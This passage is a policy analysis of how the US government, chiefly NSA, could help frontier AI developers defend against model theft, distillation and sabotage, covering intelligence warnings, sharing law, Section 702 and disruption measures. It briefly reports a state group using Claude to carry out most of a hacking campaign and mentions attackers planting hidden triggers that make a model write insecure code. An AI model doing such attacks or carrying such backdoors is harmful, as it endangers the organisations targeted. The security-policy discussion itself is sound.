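NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which includes the AI Security Center, is the most direct existing model for the new partnerships. It gives defense contractors free threat intelligence and penetration tests, in which testers try to break in and report the weaknesses they find. It also publishes advice on AI security. A separate Department of Defense program offers contractors free forensics and malware analysis, which help a company work out what happened in a break-in.

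Mitch and colleagues list these services but give no measure of how many attacks the services have prevented. The number of companies that sign up wouldn't show this either, because a company may join a free program and hardly use it. Better evidence would include how quickly partners fixed the flaws NSA found and how often a warning led to the discovery of a real intruder.

The AI Security Center's early work with AI companies has had at least some influence. In April 2024 it published a joint guide, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. According to a review cited by Mitch and colleagues, the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on this guide, among other standards. The companies could use the advice without giving NSA any access to their networks. The review doesn't show how well they followed it.

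Defense contractors' contracts also require them to protect certain defense information and report cyber incidents, which NSPM-11 doesn't require of AI developers. The Department of Defense at first let contractors certify their own compliance, but a 2019 audit of a sample found that they didn't consistently apply the required controls. Some lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win contracts. The audit provides little evidence about the value of NSA's help, but it shows why an agency should check a company's claim that it has fixed a problem.

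### What developers can buy for themselves

RAND's security levels describe attackers, so matching the six forms of help to them takes some judgment. The table gives a rough match.

| Form of help | What a developer can buy or do itself | What it needs the state for | Levels where state help matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Buy commercial reports; share findings with other developers | Secret information about foreign states' plans and methods | SL4 and SL5 |
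| Red-team exercises | Hire commercial testers | Testers who can imitate state hackers using secret intelligence | SL4 and SL5 |
| Staff vetting | Check references; monitor access | Searches of government records | SL4 and SL5 |
| Joint research | Improve its own software and hardware | Money for long projects; restricted government technology | SL4 and SL5 |
| Data center protection | Hire guards; control entry; isolate networks | Counterintelligence, supplier checks and probably money | SL5 |
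| Contractor-style support | Hire testers and forensic experts | Mainly the secret intelligence that comes with it | SL2 and SL3, for companies with weak security |

The state contributes most at the highest security levels. A developer still working toward SL3 can pay for most of its remaining improvements itself, though a government warning would still be useful.

Nevo's plan also shows that most of this work doesn't require an agency with a dual mandate. He assigns vetting mainly to CISA and the clearance agency, research to DARPA and the National Science Foundation, and supply-chain mapping to the Department of Commerce. NSA helps audit software, but he relies on intelligence and military agencies most for red-team exercises and threat intelligence. A government could therefore separate much of its defensive help from its foreign operations with little loss. Separation is harder for those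 two services, because they are more valuable when the people providing them know how foreign attackers work.

He presents the plan as a way of keeping options open. The government would develop the tools for SL5 over two or three years, and companies or agencies could adopt them later if models became important enough. This avoids slowing developers down today, but an option is only useful if someone can exercise it in time. A company can install a new software tool fairly quickly, but it can't move its training into a secure data center until someone has built one.

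Guidance is easier to provide. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bill introduced in the House in 2025, would have NSA write a security playbook for AI developers. Its text may since have become law through an annual intelligence or defense authorization act, but the playbook would still only be advice. Such guidance is clearly needed. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from SL2 to SL4 with five sets of existing standards and found that several important measures had no detailed standard. NSA is well placed to help write these standards because it knows a lot about state attackers. But the most useful details might be secret, and a developer's engineers might not be allowed to read them.

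### Voluntary help and its limits

Since NSPM-11 covers only willing companies, its effect depends on who volunteers. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American regimes that make organizations meet security standards, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals, health care and payment cards. They concluded that such regimes need a capable body in charge, clear requirements, independent checks and a way to enforce the rules, and that compliance suffered when one of these was weak.

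The electricity industry had voluntary reliability standards for years, but some companies didn't fully follow them. After the 2003 blackout, the largest in the grid's history, Congress passed a law in 2005 that allowed penalties for breaking the rules. In health care, the government at first relied mostly on organizations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread failures.

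On this basis, Mitch and colleagues give voluntary cooperation between government and AI developers a low rating for the security it would achieve, and binding government standards a high one. They also expect binding standards to burden companies the most, perhaps by slowing research and putting smaller developers at a disadvantage. These ratings are informed guesses, because they couldn't get enough public data to establish which existing regime produces the best security, and they spoke to relatively few current employees of AI companies.

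Binding rules can also fail if the agency responsible for them neglects its work. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants. The number of investigators enforcing health-privacy rules fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, even as incidents and complaints rose. A government that made AI security compulsory but didn't hire enough inspectors could create a lot of paperwork without improving security much.

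Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat frontier developers' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. NSPM-11's voluntary partnerships only partly meet that standard.

### The subsidy objection

Free government help could reward companies for spending too little on security. Many frontier developers have plenty of money and technical skill. If the NSA tests their networks for free, they may cancel tests they would otherwise have bought, and taxpayers would pay for the tests without making the networks more secure.

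There is some evidence that developers have aimed too low. Nevo points to Google DeepMind's commitment to use SL2 security for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 isn't meant to stop crime syndicates or disgruntled employees. He also found that OpenAI's published framework didn't commit to concrete security measures for models that significantly raised the risk of biological or chemical terrorism. Both companies may have strengthened their plans since, but the objection is reasonable if a developer can afford better security and chooses not to buy it.

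Nevo's explanation for low spending is also a reply to this objection. A company bears only part of the harm when someone steals or sabotages its model, and it may lose ground to rivals if it alone spends heavily on protection. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, connects the issue to the American lead over China, in which the public has a stake regardless of one company's profits.

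Some made-up numbers show when a subsidy makes sense. Suppose a theft would cost the company $100 million and everyone else $1 billion, and a security measure would reduce the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. The measure is worth $10 million to the company and $110 million to society as a whole.

- **If it costs $5 million,** the company should buy it anyway. Providing it free is a gift to shareholders.
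- **If it costs $20 million,** the company won't buy it, although society would gain far more than the cost. A subsidy of a little over $10 million would change the decision.

The government could also require the company to pay the full $20 million, so the reply shows that leaving everything to the market is a bad idea, but not that taxpayers should cover the cost. The case for direct help is stronger when no company can buy the measure at any price. For example, no rule can make a developer search intelligence files that it isn't allowed to see.

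It would make sense for an agency to offer free help mainly with what only the state can provide, and to charge for ordinary services that companies can get elsewhere. The agency could also require a developer to reach SL3 and pass an independent audit before getting free help toward SL4 or SL5. That would keep some pressure on developers to spend their own money on security.

Strict conditions on help could exclude the developers with the worst security, who may need it most, and discourage companies from volunteering. Warnings about an attack in progress should therefore be free and unconditional. Conditions are better suited to expensive, planned help, such as long red-team exercises or space in a government-funded data center, where the agency has time to check what the company has already done for itself.

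## How intelligence reaches a developer, and what comes back

A developer that receives an intelligence warning usually sees a few sentences of a much longer secret report. Officials remove the rest to protect the source, and they usually want the developer to search its own systems and tell them what it finds. A warning can be delayed and lose useful detail before it reaches the company. Sharing the findings raises the problem of what else an agency may do with the company's data.

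### One warning, step by step

The following example is invented, including its dates and figures.

On day 0, NSA copies thousands of files from a server abroad that a state hacking group uses. One file lists the work addresses of twelve engineers at an American AI developer, next to the name of the product they use to log in remotely. Analysts start with the subjects that the Director of National Intelligence ranks highest. If AI developers ranked low, the file might go unread until after a theft. In this example, an analyst opens it on day 3.

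The analyst's managers then decide whether a warning is worth the risk to the source. If only five hackers have seen the list and the developer suddenly locks those twelve accounts, the hackers may work out that someone is reading their server. The intelligence agencies' standing duty to warn doesn't require a warning here, because it covers threats of killing, serious injury and kidnapping but not the theft of files.

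Suppose a theft would cost the developer and the public $1 billion, and NSA values its access to the server at $500 million.

- **A full warning** names the engineers and cuts the chance of theft from 50 to 20 percent, which is worth $300 million. It has a 20 percent chance of exposing the source, at an expected cost of $100 million. The net gain is $200 million.
- **A vague warning** cuts the chance of theft only to 45 percent, which is worth $50 million. It has a 2 percent chance of exposing the source, at an expected cost of $10 million. The net gain is $40 million.

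The full warning is much better for the country, but NSA bears the loss of the source, while others bear most of the cost of a theft. If NSA's managers gave the theft a quarter of its true weight, they would value the full warning at minus $25 million and the vague one at plus $2.5 million, so they would send the vague one. This is a serious argument against letting the owner of a source decide on warnings. Moving the defensive staff to another agency wouldn't solve the problem, though, because NSA would still own the source and the defenders might have less influence from outside.

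On day 6 the managers approve a release. An editor writes a version without the source details, called a tearline because it traditionally sat below a line where a reader could tear the page. The editor removes the group's name, the date and the list of engineers, leaving only a notice that foreign hackers may be interested in remote logins at AI companies. Executive Order 13636, which Barack Obama signed in 2013, required agencies to produce unclassified reports for companies that hackers were targeting, but also to protect intelligence sources. A developer with staff who hold security clearances might get a fuller briefing.

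An FBI agent delivers the notice on day 8, after the agencies have agreed which of them should make contact. The developer's security team checks that the notice is genuine and starts searching. On day 10 it finds that someone has logged in to two accounts from an unfamiliar internet address. The team might have found nothing if the company had kept login records for only a week, or if the editor had also cut the words about remote logins.

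The company's lawyers then decide what it may share, and on day 14 the company sends the address to the FBI, which passes it to NSA. Analysts search their existing collection for the address and find that the group used it against a second company.

The second company gains the most from this exchange. Eight days may be too long for the first, because a thief with a fast link could copy the weights within hours. A warning on day 8 is much more useful to a company whose output cap makes the transfer take more than two weeks.

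Agencies also use real warnings to request information. In August 2026, the FBI, NSA and the Cyber National Mission Force, a part of Cyber Command that operates against foreign hackers, warned about a Chinese hacking group, according to a press release by NSA (2026). FBI and NSA's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) tells victims to contact the FBI with the time and type of incident, the equipment involved and the name of the company. NSA has a separate contact for its own clients. One of the three organizations giving this defensive advice has the job of disrupting the attacker, so a cautious company might want to know what the FBI will pass to the other two before it replies.

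### The September 2026 advisory

Agencies can also publish a warning, which reaches every developer at once, but attackers can read it too. The main public example on AI is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which the NSA, CISA and the FBI released on 8 September 2026.

The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, over millions of exchanges, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They said distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy, and that the companies hid the origin of their requests by spreading them over many accounts and intermediaries. They also said the Chinese government was probably aware of this, which is a much weaker charge than ordering it.

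AP noted in *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* that the accusation was more detailed than earlier American ones. The agencies listed 18 American models and the skills Moonshot sought from them, such as software engineering and mathematics. They also disputed the $5.6 million training cost that DeepSeek had published for its V3 model, because the figure leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation.

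The agencies didn't show the account records, messages or intercepted documents behind these claims, so readers can't tell how much came from spying and how much from American developers' own logs. Some of it probably didn't come from logs, because Anthropic can see which outputs a customer received but not whether Moonshot used them to train Kimi K3. To know that, the agencies would need a source inside Moonshot, intercepted communications or a technical comparison of the two models.

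Some details look careless. The agencies say DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, and they date R1's release to early 2025. But their list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek later updated both V3 and R1, which might explain part of the mismatch, but the agencies don't mention the updates. The Moonshot list includes Google's image model twice, once under its nickname, and an OpenAI model that anyone may download. These slips don't refute the main charge, but they matter more than usual because the agencies ask readers to trust evidence they can't see.

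Anthropic had published firmer numbers in February 2026, reporting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 per account. A busy programmer could easily reach that in a few months, so many of the accounts may have looked ordinary individually. The companies that Anthropic and OpenAI accused early that year included DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic could count the traffic directly, so its numbers are more solid than its conclusions about who was behind the accounts. It also competes with the companies it accused.

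In April, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made similar accusations in a memorandum. He promised to share information about distillation attempts with American AI companies and help them coordinate, Security Management reported. The joint advisory followed more than four months later. The agencies may have warned developers privately in the meantime, but the public information seems to have come first from Anthropic rather than the government, since the company had disclosed the outline of the problem seven months before the advisory.

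The agencies gave developers three main pieces of advice:

- Look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use.
- Subtly change the answers that suspected distillers receive, so that the answers are worth less as training data.
- Compare findings with other developers, cloud providers and the services that resell access to models.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists warning signs of distillation, including accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their maximum use almost immediately. The agencies suggest that a developer could quietly send suspected distillers to a weaker model, or use differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a model's outputs but can make the model less accurate.

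Secretly giving worse answers could hurt innocent customers. A company with programmers in several time zones might also use a model day and night, and it wouldn't know why the model had got worse. The agencies advise developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, which could otherwise make their test results misleading. Developers would be wise to check accounts carefully before degrading them, especially because an honest customer could at least appeal a closed account.

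China rejected the accusations the next day. According to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the Chinese commerce ministry called them groundless in fact and law, and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including American companies that have distilled Chinese models. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States uses the accusations as a pretext to act against Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately reply to AP's request for comment.

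The ministry is right that distillation is common. The three agencies also call it a legitimate technique, and Johnson (2026) points out in *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* that American developers face lawsuits for allegedly training on other people's work without permission. But distilling an openly released model is different from using disguised accounts to get around a ban. On that point, the ministry complained that American companies' geographic restrictions are unfair, which sounds more like a justification than a denial.

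Its best argument is that the United States used security agencies to protect the interests of particular companies. This matters for an agency with a dual mandate, because if NSA treats breaking an American company's terms of use as a national security threat, that company's foreign competitors become natural targets for NSA spying. The United States answers that these models have military and intelligence uses, so copying them is more than a commercial dispute. That is plausible for the most capable models, but less so for the customer service dialogue skills that the agencies say Alibaba extracted.

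### What a company may send back

Developers need some legal protection before they share their findings. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other. Typical examples are a malicious internet address and a description of how an intruder got past a security control.

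Before sharing information under the Act, a company must remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. To be protected when sharing with the government, a company normally has to go through the Department of Homeland Security. Congress let the president add another channel, but not at the Department of Defense, and it explicitly named NSA in that exclusion. Homeland Security still passes the information on to several departments, including Defense, so it can reach NSA that way.

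Federal agencies may use what they receive for these purposes:

- protecting computer systems and the information on them;
- identifying a cyber threat, including its source, or a security flaw;
- responding to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, or to a serious threat to a child;
- investigating or prosecuting certain crimes, including hacking, identity fraud, espionage and theft of trade secrets.

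Government agencies may not use information shared under the Act to regulate the lawful activities of the company that shared it, although the information can inform new rules on cyber threats. This limit should reassure a developer that fears enforcement by the agency it asked for help, but it doesn't protect information shared outside the Act.

The Act does not clearly cover distillation, because its definition of a cyber threat excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service or a consumer license. Large distillation campaigns usually involve other conduct too, such as using false identities and trying to get past safeguards, so many probably qualify. A careful company lawyer might still hesitate to rely on the Act. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover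 much of what AI companies need, but that he would add definitions for distillation attacks.

The Act expired on 30 September 2025, the date Congress originally set, and has lapsed twice in all, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), a blog post from 23 November. In February 2026 Congress renewed it until 30 September. A short-term funding bill then moved that deadline to 11 December, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

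A longer renewal has support from both parties, but Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked it. He wants to add a provision against officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Supporters are trying to bypass him by putting the renewal in the annual defense bill. The House version of that bill would extend the Act to 2035, and 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep that extension, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. A separate House bill on frontier AI would also renew the Act and have government auditors examine how developers protect model weights, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

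Sharing remains legal during a lapse, but companies lose the legal protections for it, so their lawyers have to consider each exchange more carefully. Daniel said he hadn't seen much change among companies that already share, but thought the uncertainty might discourage others from starting. Frontier developers are fairly new to this kind of cooperation, so short renewals may affect them more than they affect banks or power companies with established arrangements.

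Mandatory reporting would depend less on companies' willingness to share information. Once CISA finishes its rules under a 2022 law, operators of critical infrastructure will have to report serious incidents to it within 72 hours. CISA missed deadlines for the rules in October 2025 and May 2026, and in late September it had given no update on its latest target, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*. The law may cover large frontier developers as part of the information technology sector, depending on the rules' final wording.

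### Searching for victims under Section 702

Some warnings start with a search of messages the government has already collected. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) has let it target foreigners abroad without an individual warrant and compel American communications companies to help. When a target writes to or about an American, the government may collect that message too.

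The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) lists the program's approved subjects as counterterrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and drug trafficking. The board's staff wrote the report, and the board didn't vote on it because it lacked a quorum. Cybersecurity isn't a separate category, but state hackers fit easily under foreign governments. It is harder to place a private Chinese AI company there if Beijing merely knew what the company was doing, though some of its employees might have relevant information about the government.

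To find victims, the FBI can search the collected messages for an American company's name or internet addresses. In 2022 Section 702 helped it discover that state-supported hackers had entered the systems of several American utilities. It warned the operators and helped them expel the hackers, according to Reader Supported News' *Watchdog Urges Extending Surveillance Law With New Limits*. A frontier developer could benefit in the same way, particularly if it had not noticed the intrusion.

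The FBI can search only the part of the unfiltered collection connected to its national security investigations. That part accounted for about 3 percent of targets in 2025. The NSA holds much more, so moving victim warnings entirely to law enforcement would lose some of the program's value unless the NSA kept searching on the FBI's behalf.

Privacy advocates object that a search meant to help a victim can bring up that person's private messages. In 2018 the court that supervises this surveillance reported thousands of improper FBI searches, including searches for crime victims and for people who had reported crimes, according to CDT's *Internal Procedures Will Not Fix FISA 702* (2023). A developer that reports a theft would fall into both groups.

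Sharon Bradford Franklin, then the privacy board's chair, argued that most defensive searches raise the same privacy risks as other searches about Americans. She added that in the FBI's strongest examples, the government could probably have shown probable cause or used an exception for consent or an emergency, according to excerpts published by the Brennan Center. CyberScoop reported that the board recommended requiring court approval for FBI searches about Americans, with exceptions concerning victims and consent.

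The case for easier searches depends on how much faster they are and how often they reveal a threat nobody would otherwise have found. The director of the FBI (2023) told the Senate's majority leader that Section 702 was invaluable against malicious hackers and offered declassified examples. EPIC, a privacy group, responded to such claims by saying that too little information is public to tell whether the program is necessary for cybersecurity. A few successes show that the program can help, but not how many warnings a consent rule would have delayed.

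Consent should be easier to arrange for developers than for most victims. A company could agree in advance to searches for its own domains and internet addresses. This would avoid a delay during an attack and avoid tipping off an insider who might see a last-minute request. But a company can't consent to searches for its employees' private accounts, which a foreign service may well use to approach them. The government would still need another legal basis for those searches.

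The FBI has become much more cautious since Congress tightened the rules in 2024. Its searches about Americans fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, and 98.5 percent complied with the rules between April and November 2024. The privacy board's staff think the reforms are working so far, but they worry that paperwork and fear of punishment discourage agents from running useful searches. The figures don't show whether the searches agents stopped running were needless or would have produced warnings.

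Section 702 expired in June 2026, but surveillance can continue until March 2027 because the court had already authorized it (Fortune, 2026). In November, three senior officials, including Clayton, asked Congress to renew the program before the new Democratic majority takes over in January, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). More than two dozen advocacy groups want a warrant requirement and asked leaders to keep any renewal out of the defense bill, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. Supporters of the 2015 sharing law are counting on the same bill, so a fight over surveillance could also delay that law's much less controversial protections.

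### Choosing foreign targets from a company's data

When a developer shares information for defense, an agency can often also use it to choose foreign targets. Suppose a developer reports the email addresses of 50 accounts that have been harvesting its model's outputs. An NSA analyst could consider each address for surveillance under Section 702, but would need reason to believe that its owner was a foreigner abroad who was likely to have relevant intelligence. That test applies to the account's owner, so a lead isn't ruled out simply because it came from a company that wanted help.

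The 2015 Act also lets agencies use shared information to identify the source of a threat. Cyber Command could argue that it may go further and take the source's server offline, since that would protect the developer's systems. Agencies would find it harder to justify using the same information to study a Chinese company's research plans, because that isn't one of the permitted purposes.

If a developer gives an agency information under a separate partnership agreement, the limits on how the agency may use it depend mostly on that agreement and on the general rules for intelligence agencies. NSPM-11 contains no public rule on this, while Australian law restricts what the country's agencies may do with some information that companies report. Even with a clear rule, an outside overseer might struggle to tell where a particular lead came from.

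Many developers would be glad to see an agency pursue the people copying their models. But some of the reported accounts may belong to innocent customers abroad, who have less protection from American surveillance than Americans do. If those customers think an automatic fraud alert could put them under NSA surveillance, they may move to another provider. A developer with a large foreign business therefore has its own reasons to want a narrow agreement, such as one that lets the agency pursue confirmed attackers but not search the rest of the data for foreigners of intelligence value.

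### A sharing center for AI companies

Many industries already have information sharing and analysis centers, which collect reports from member organizations, compare them and pass on the results. These centers can also spread government warnings quickly. WaterISAC, the water industry's center, relayed the distillation advisory in *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) two days after the advisory's release.

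Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose a center for AI, set up through the Department of Homeland Security, where frontier developers and national security agencies would share threat intelligence with each other. They focus mainly on attackers who tamper with a model, for example by planting a hidden trigger that makes it write insecure code. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had also called for an AI center led by Homeland Security.

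A center would help most with attacks spread across several companies. Suppose each developer investigates only groups of more than 1,000 linked accounts. None of them would investigate a distiller with 600 accounts at each of four developers, but a center that compared their reports could see all 2,400. The center could do this without spying if the companies used a common format and were willing to share.

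A center could also limit what the intelligence agencies learn about developers. Its staff could remove a victim's name before sending an attacker's address to NSA, so that the agency got a useful lead without learning which company had a weakness. But analysts would have to send any follow-up questions through the center, which might delay answers by days. Under Banerjee and Aarne's proposal, the agencies would take part directly, which is faster but gives up much of that protection. Developers might prefer CISA to be the only agency involved, at least until they know what the others do with their reports.

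Rivals would also have to trust each other. A report about an attack may reveal which products a company uses or which of its models customers value most, and competitors could benefit from either. The antitrust exemption in the 2015 Act lowers the legal risk of sharing such reports but doesn't make companies want to share them. A center with only two or three active members would miss much of what it was meant to find. The center would also do little to speed up secret warnings, because NSA would still have to decide what to release.

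## How states disrupt foreign thieves and misusers

When a developer or an agency knows who is behind an attack, it can try to stop the attackers as well as keep them out. The mildest measure is closing the attackers' accounts, which a developer can do without the government. The strongest is a military or intelligence operation against computers abroad. Judges, prosecutors and economic departments control the measures in between, so no single American agency can take all of them.

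| Measure | American legal basis | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts | The developer's terms of use | The company |
| Prosecution | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act; Economic Espionage Act | Prosecutors and a grand jury, then a trial court |
| Sanctions | International Emergency Economic Powers Act; Executive Order 13694 | The Treasury, after consulting the State and Justice departments |
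| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act | A committee of departments led by Commerce |
| Seizing servers or deleting malware | Warrants under the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure | A judge |
| Military cyber operations | Section 394 of title 10 of the US Code | The president, or an official with delegated authority |
| Covert action by an intelligence agency | National Security Act | The president, in a written finding |

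### Closing accounts

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude and later attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. The company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic investigated for about ten days and closed accounts as it found them. It also warned the victims and shared its findings with government agencies and other companies, according to National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*.

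Anthropic's response took ten days, which is faster than a court can act, and the company didn't have to prove its case to anyone. But outsiders can't easily check the attribution, because Anthropic published few technical traces. It also didn't report how long the group stayed away or whether the group moved to another model. No company can ban the users of an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's.

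Bans haven't ended misuse of Anthropic's service. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report covers 37 GTG labels. That number might reflect more attackers or better detection, so it is weak evidence of whether bans discourage anyone.

### Prosecuting the thief

The best-documented prosecution for stealing AI secrets is of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. In May 2022 he began copying confidential files to a personal account, and prosecutors said at trial that he took more than 500 over about a year, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The trade secrets concerned the chips, hardware and software that Google uses to train large models, not model weights. During this period a Chinese start-up offered to make him chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China.

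A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, which require proof that the thief intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. Chhabria found too little evidence of this, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

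The trade secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reported that the standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which the judge thought didn't fully reflect the seriousness of the theft.

Prosecutors had a favorable case against Ding because he lived in California and had used Google's own systems, and because Google cooperated. When the FBI arrested him in 2024, an official quoted by the Justice Department said that existing relationships with companies help speed up priority investigations. Even so, the indictment came almost two years after the first upload, and the sentence more than four years after it.

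The ruling also shows that an intelligence agency can be confident of something that prosecutors can't prove in court. Analysts might reasonably conclude from secret sources that a theft served the Chinese state, but prosecutors would need evidence they could show a jury. Even with that evidence, they often can't get a state hacker into court. In 2014, the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none of them has stood trial.

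### Sanctions and export controls

Economic measures require less proof than a criminal trial and can reach companies abroad. In January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company that it linked to the Chinese state hacking group Flax Typhoon. Sanctions freeze a company's assets in the United States and bar Americans from dealing with it. Little public evidence shows how much the sanctions harmed Integrity Technology, and a firm that works mainly for Chinese customers may not have lost much.

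Export controls had a much clearer effect on Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese maker of memory chips. American prosecutors accused it of using secrets stolen from its American rival Micron. The Commerce Department restricted exports to Jinhua in October 2018, its American suppliers withdrew, and it halted production within months. The department cited a threat to American suppliers of military chips, so it didn't have to prove theft. A judge acquitted Jinhua of the criminal charges in 2024. Export controls can therefore stop a factory without the evidence needed for a criminal conviction, which makes them powerful but also makes mistakes more likely.

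Export controls would do much less against someone who has already stolen weights. A chip factory needs a continuing supply of foreign machines, parts and servicing, but a model needs only enough computing power to run it. The 2-terabyte model from the first section fits in the memory of 25 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each (2,000 ÷ 80), or seven chips if the thief compresses the weights to a quarter of their size. No export control will keep 25 chips from a major state. Controls can still limit how many copies the thief runs at once, which matters a lot if the thief wants to serve millions of users or run thousands of automated hackers.

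### Deleting malware with a court's permission

The FBI can also act directly on hacked computers if a judge approves. A 2016 change to the federal rules lets one judge authorize remote searches of hacked computers in many parts of the country. The Justice Department announced three such operations against Chinese state hackers in 2024 and early 2025:

- **January 2024:** The FBI deleted malware from hundreds of American routers that the group Volt Typhoon was using to hide its attacks on critical infrastructure.
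- **September 2024:** It took control of a network of more than 200,000 hacked devices around the world, which Integrity Technology ran, and disabled the malware on them.
- **January 2025:** It finished deleting a version of PlugX, spying software used by a group called Mustang Panda.

The operation against PlugX malware has the most precise figures. Before using the delete commands, the FBI tested them to confirm that they wouldn't disturb normal functions or collect content, according to the Justice Department. Prosecutors obtained nine warrants between August 2024 and 3 January 2025, when the operation ended. The warrants covered only American computers and networks, of which the FBI cleaned about 4,258. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reported that a parallel effort in ten other countries targeted 5,539 internet addresses.

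These numbers show how many victims got help, not how much spying the FBI prevented. The FBI notified American owners only through their internet providers, and it didn't need the owners' consent to delete the files. This seems sensible for home computers, since most owners would never have found the malware. But a frontier developer would probably object if the government changed files on its servers without asking, even to remove malware.

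### Military operations and who approves them

Section 394 of title 10 directs the secretary of war to prepare for cyber operations and, "when appropriately authorized", to carry them out in defense of the United States and its allies. The section expressly covers responses to malicious cyber activity by a foreign power against a "United States person". An American AI company is such a person, so theft of its weights by a foreign intelligence service fits the wording well. Distillation of its model by a Chinese company acting on its own initiative fits less well, because that company may not be a foreign power. However, the section lists responses to foreign powers only as an example of the operations it covers.

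In 2018 Congress made clear that military cyber operations may take place outside armed conflict. It also classed clandestine ones as traditional military activity, so they don't need the presidential finding that covert action requires. Section 394 doesn't approve any particular operation, so someone with authority still has to do that and, in some cases, then notify Congress.

In the same year, the Pentagon adopted a doctrine called "defend forward". Its forces would now disrupt hackers "before they reach U.S. networks", according to Air University's *White House Releases First National Cyber Strategy in 15 Years*. Protecting an AI developer this way would mean acting against a foreign group while it was still choosing targets or preparing its tools.

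In August 2018, Trump made such operations easier to approve by issuing a classified memorandum, NSPM-13. It ended the requirement to seek the president's approval for cyber operations outside American networks, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Biden Administration Reviewing Trump-Era Cyber Memorandum*. The State Department and others complained that the military could then act without considering diplomacy. Under Joe Biden, agencies reportedly agreed to give the department more say over when to warn a country that American forces would enter its networks, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*.

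The exact procedure is secret, but the agencies' interests are fairly clear. Suppose a Chinese group stores its hacking tools on a rented server in Germany, and Cyber Command wants to disable the server. NSA may prefer to keep reading it, the FBI may want it as evidence, and the State Department will worry about Germany's reaction. Military planners have to weigh what an operation would achieve against the intelligence that would be lost. The developer whose model is at risk takes no part in this discussion and may never learn of it.

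Cyber Command has publicly acknowledged few operations in any detail. The clearest example of disruption is its 2018 action against the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American social media accounts. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that the command cut off the company's internet access on the day of the congressional elections and for about a day afterwards. Trump confirmed in 2020 that he had authorized the operation. The operation apparently achieved its narrow goal, but people linked to the company were running new influence campaigns before the 2020 election.

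The command also sends teams abroad, at the invitation of foreign governments, to look for hackers on those governments' networks. General Timothy Haugh told the Senate in 2024 that the teams had gone on 22 missions to 17 countries in 2023. The teams find malware, and the command can publish samples so that companies can block it. An AI developer could use the published samples without showing the military anything.

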